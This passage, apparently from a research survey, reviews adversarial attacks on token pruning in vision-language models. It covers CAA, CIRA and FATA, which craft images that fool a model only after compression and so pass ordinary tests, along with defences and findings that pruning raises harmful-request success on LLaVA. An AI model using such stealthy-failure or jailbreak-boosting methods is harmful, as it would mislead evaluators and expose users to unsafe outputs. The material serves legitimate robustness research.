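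They also tested an attack confined to the highest-ranked patches, which pruning keeps. It reduced accuracy on POPE by 19% for LLaVA and 74% for Qwen, relative to clean accuracy with pruning. An attacker can therefore seriously reduce accuracy by changing only the kept patches, at least on Qwen and with this large budget.

A version of CAA for attackers without access to the target model adds a border around the picture and alters it without any real limit, which produced an average gap of 30 points. Since the border is visible and covers about 30% of the patches, this version is closer to a patch attack than to a small perturbation.

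### Failures that appear only after compression

Two papers from September 2026 focus on pictures that pass a test with all tokens but fail once the system prunes some of the tokens. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a compression-specific failure as one where the model answers correctly on the clean picture with and without compression, but after the attack answers correctly only with all tokens.

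Their attack, CIRA, uses only the vision encoder. It is designed to reverse the token ranking while preserving the content of the displaced tokens, so that the full model can still use them. They tested four compression methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three sets of 1,000 questions, keeping 32 to 192 tokens. On average, the model failed only after compression on 20.35% of eligible pictures, while the attack fooled the full model on 6.92%. With VisionZip on POPE, the rate of compression-only failures rose from 7.6% at 192 tokens to 27.0% at 32.

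They also tested whether the choice of tokens causes such failures. They took images on which VEAttack had just caused a failure and swapped 7.5% of the kept tokens for discarded ones. Swaps chosen using the right answer corrected 42.0% of the failures, while random swaps corrected 17.4%. The choice of tokens clearly matters, but selecting tokens that support the right answer would probably help correct a wrong prediction whatever its cause. The random result suggests that many of these failures were fragile, which fits with taking the earliest failure from each attack.

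Li and colleagues propose a defence that compares token rankings across shifted copies of the image. It substantially weakened the CIRA attack, but an adaptive version of CIRA recovered part of its effect.

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller budget of 2/255. Its attack, FATA, lowers the encoder's attention to the 64 most important tokens while preserving their content. Yan, Chen and colleagues tested FATA on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four compression methods, keeping the fewest tokens that still gave at least 80% of the model's accuracy on clean images with all tokens. The last column counts only pictures that the model got right in the other three conditions: clean with all tokens, clean with compression, and attacked with all tokens.

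| Attack | Clean accuracy retained with all tokens | Failures after compression |
|---|---|---|
| FATA | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |

CAGE causes more failures after compression, but it also severely degrades the full model, so an ordinary test would reveal it. FATA's effect depends on the compression method. It lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures by 7 points with VisPruner and 24 points with PruMerge when 192 tokens were kept.

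Some of the 22.1% may come from pictures on which the model was already close to failing, since the chosen number of tokens is barely enough for it. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. Unlike ordinary compression, the set-up also refills the empty positions with copies of similar kept tokens.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Compression-specific failures include images that the model gets wrong only after compression, but leave out those it gets right only after compression. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of an ordinary attack made against the full model, FastV raised accuracy in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. The largest change was a gain, from 20.5% to 32.7%, for Qwen on a general test called MME. Under CAA, pruning lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons. As with earlier defences, compression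 can weaken a fixed attack and still fail against an attack designed for compressed models.

The tasks and settings differ as well. OOD-VTP's small gain on HallusionBench came from removing a quarter of the image tokens at layer 18 on clean pictures, whereas CAA's main results came from removing four fifths at layer 2. By layer 18, the text tokens have had many chances to take in the relevant information from the image. Removing more tokens also loses detail. OOD-VTP lowered Qwen's score on a test of reading text in pictures from 861 to 753 out of 1,000 when it removed 75% of the tokens.

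How tokens are chosen for removal also affects safety. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate was 54.0% with all image tokens and 52.7% after three quarters of them were removed at random. Six methods that removed the same share by importance raised the rate to between 59.8% and 63.2%. Two models that condense all the tokens into a few learned summaries had lower rates of 46.8% and 32.0%, though their training also differed.

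Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to attention weights having to add up to 1. If harmful content has total weight $S$ before this scaling and the background has $N$, the harmful share is

$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+N}.$$

With $S=1$ and $N=4$, the share is 20%. Removing three quarters of the background raises the share to 50%, while removing tokens at random leaves it about the same on average. An adversarial perturbation on the kept tokens might gain influence in the same way.

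This account doesn't explain why OOD-VTP made models refuse more often, since it also keeps the tokens that the text attends to most. Pruning in later layers might explain the difference on Qwen, but on LLaVA-OneVision, pruning worked best for refusals in the third to fifth layers. Gu and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, and pruning still gave some protection, but the attack was designed to produce harmful answers and its objective had no term for reordering the tokens. CAGE moves distorted tokens up the vision encoder's ranking, whereas OOD-VTP ranks tokens by attention inside the language model. A harder test would be a version of CAA that targets OOD-VTP's ranking. Running it against OOD-VTP and FastV at the same layers, with the same share of tokens removed, would show whether OOD-VTP's rule is harder to manipulate.
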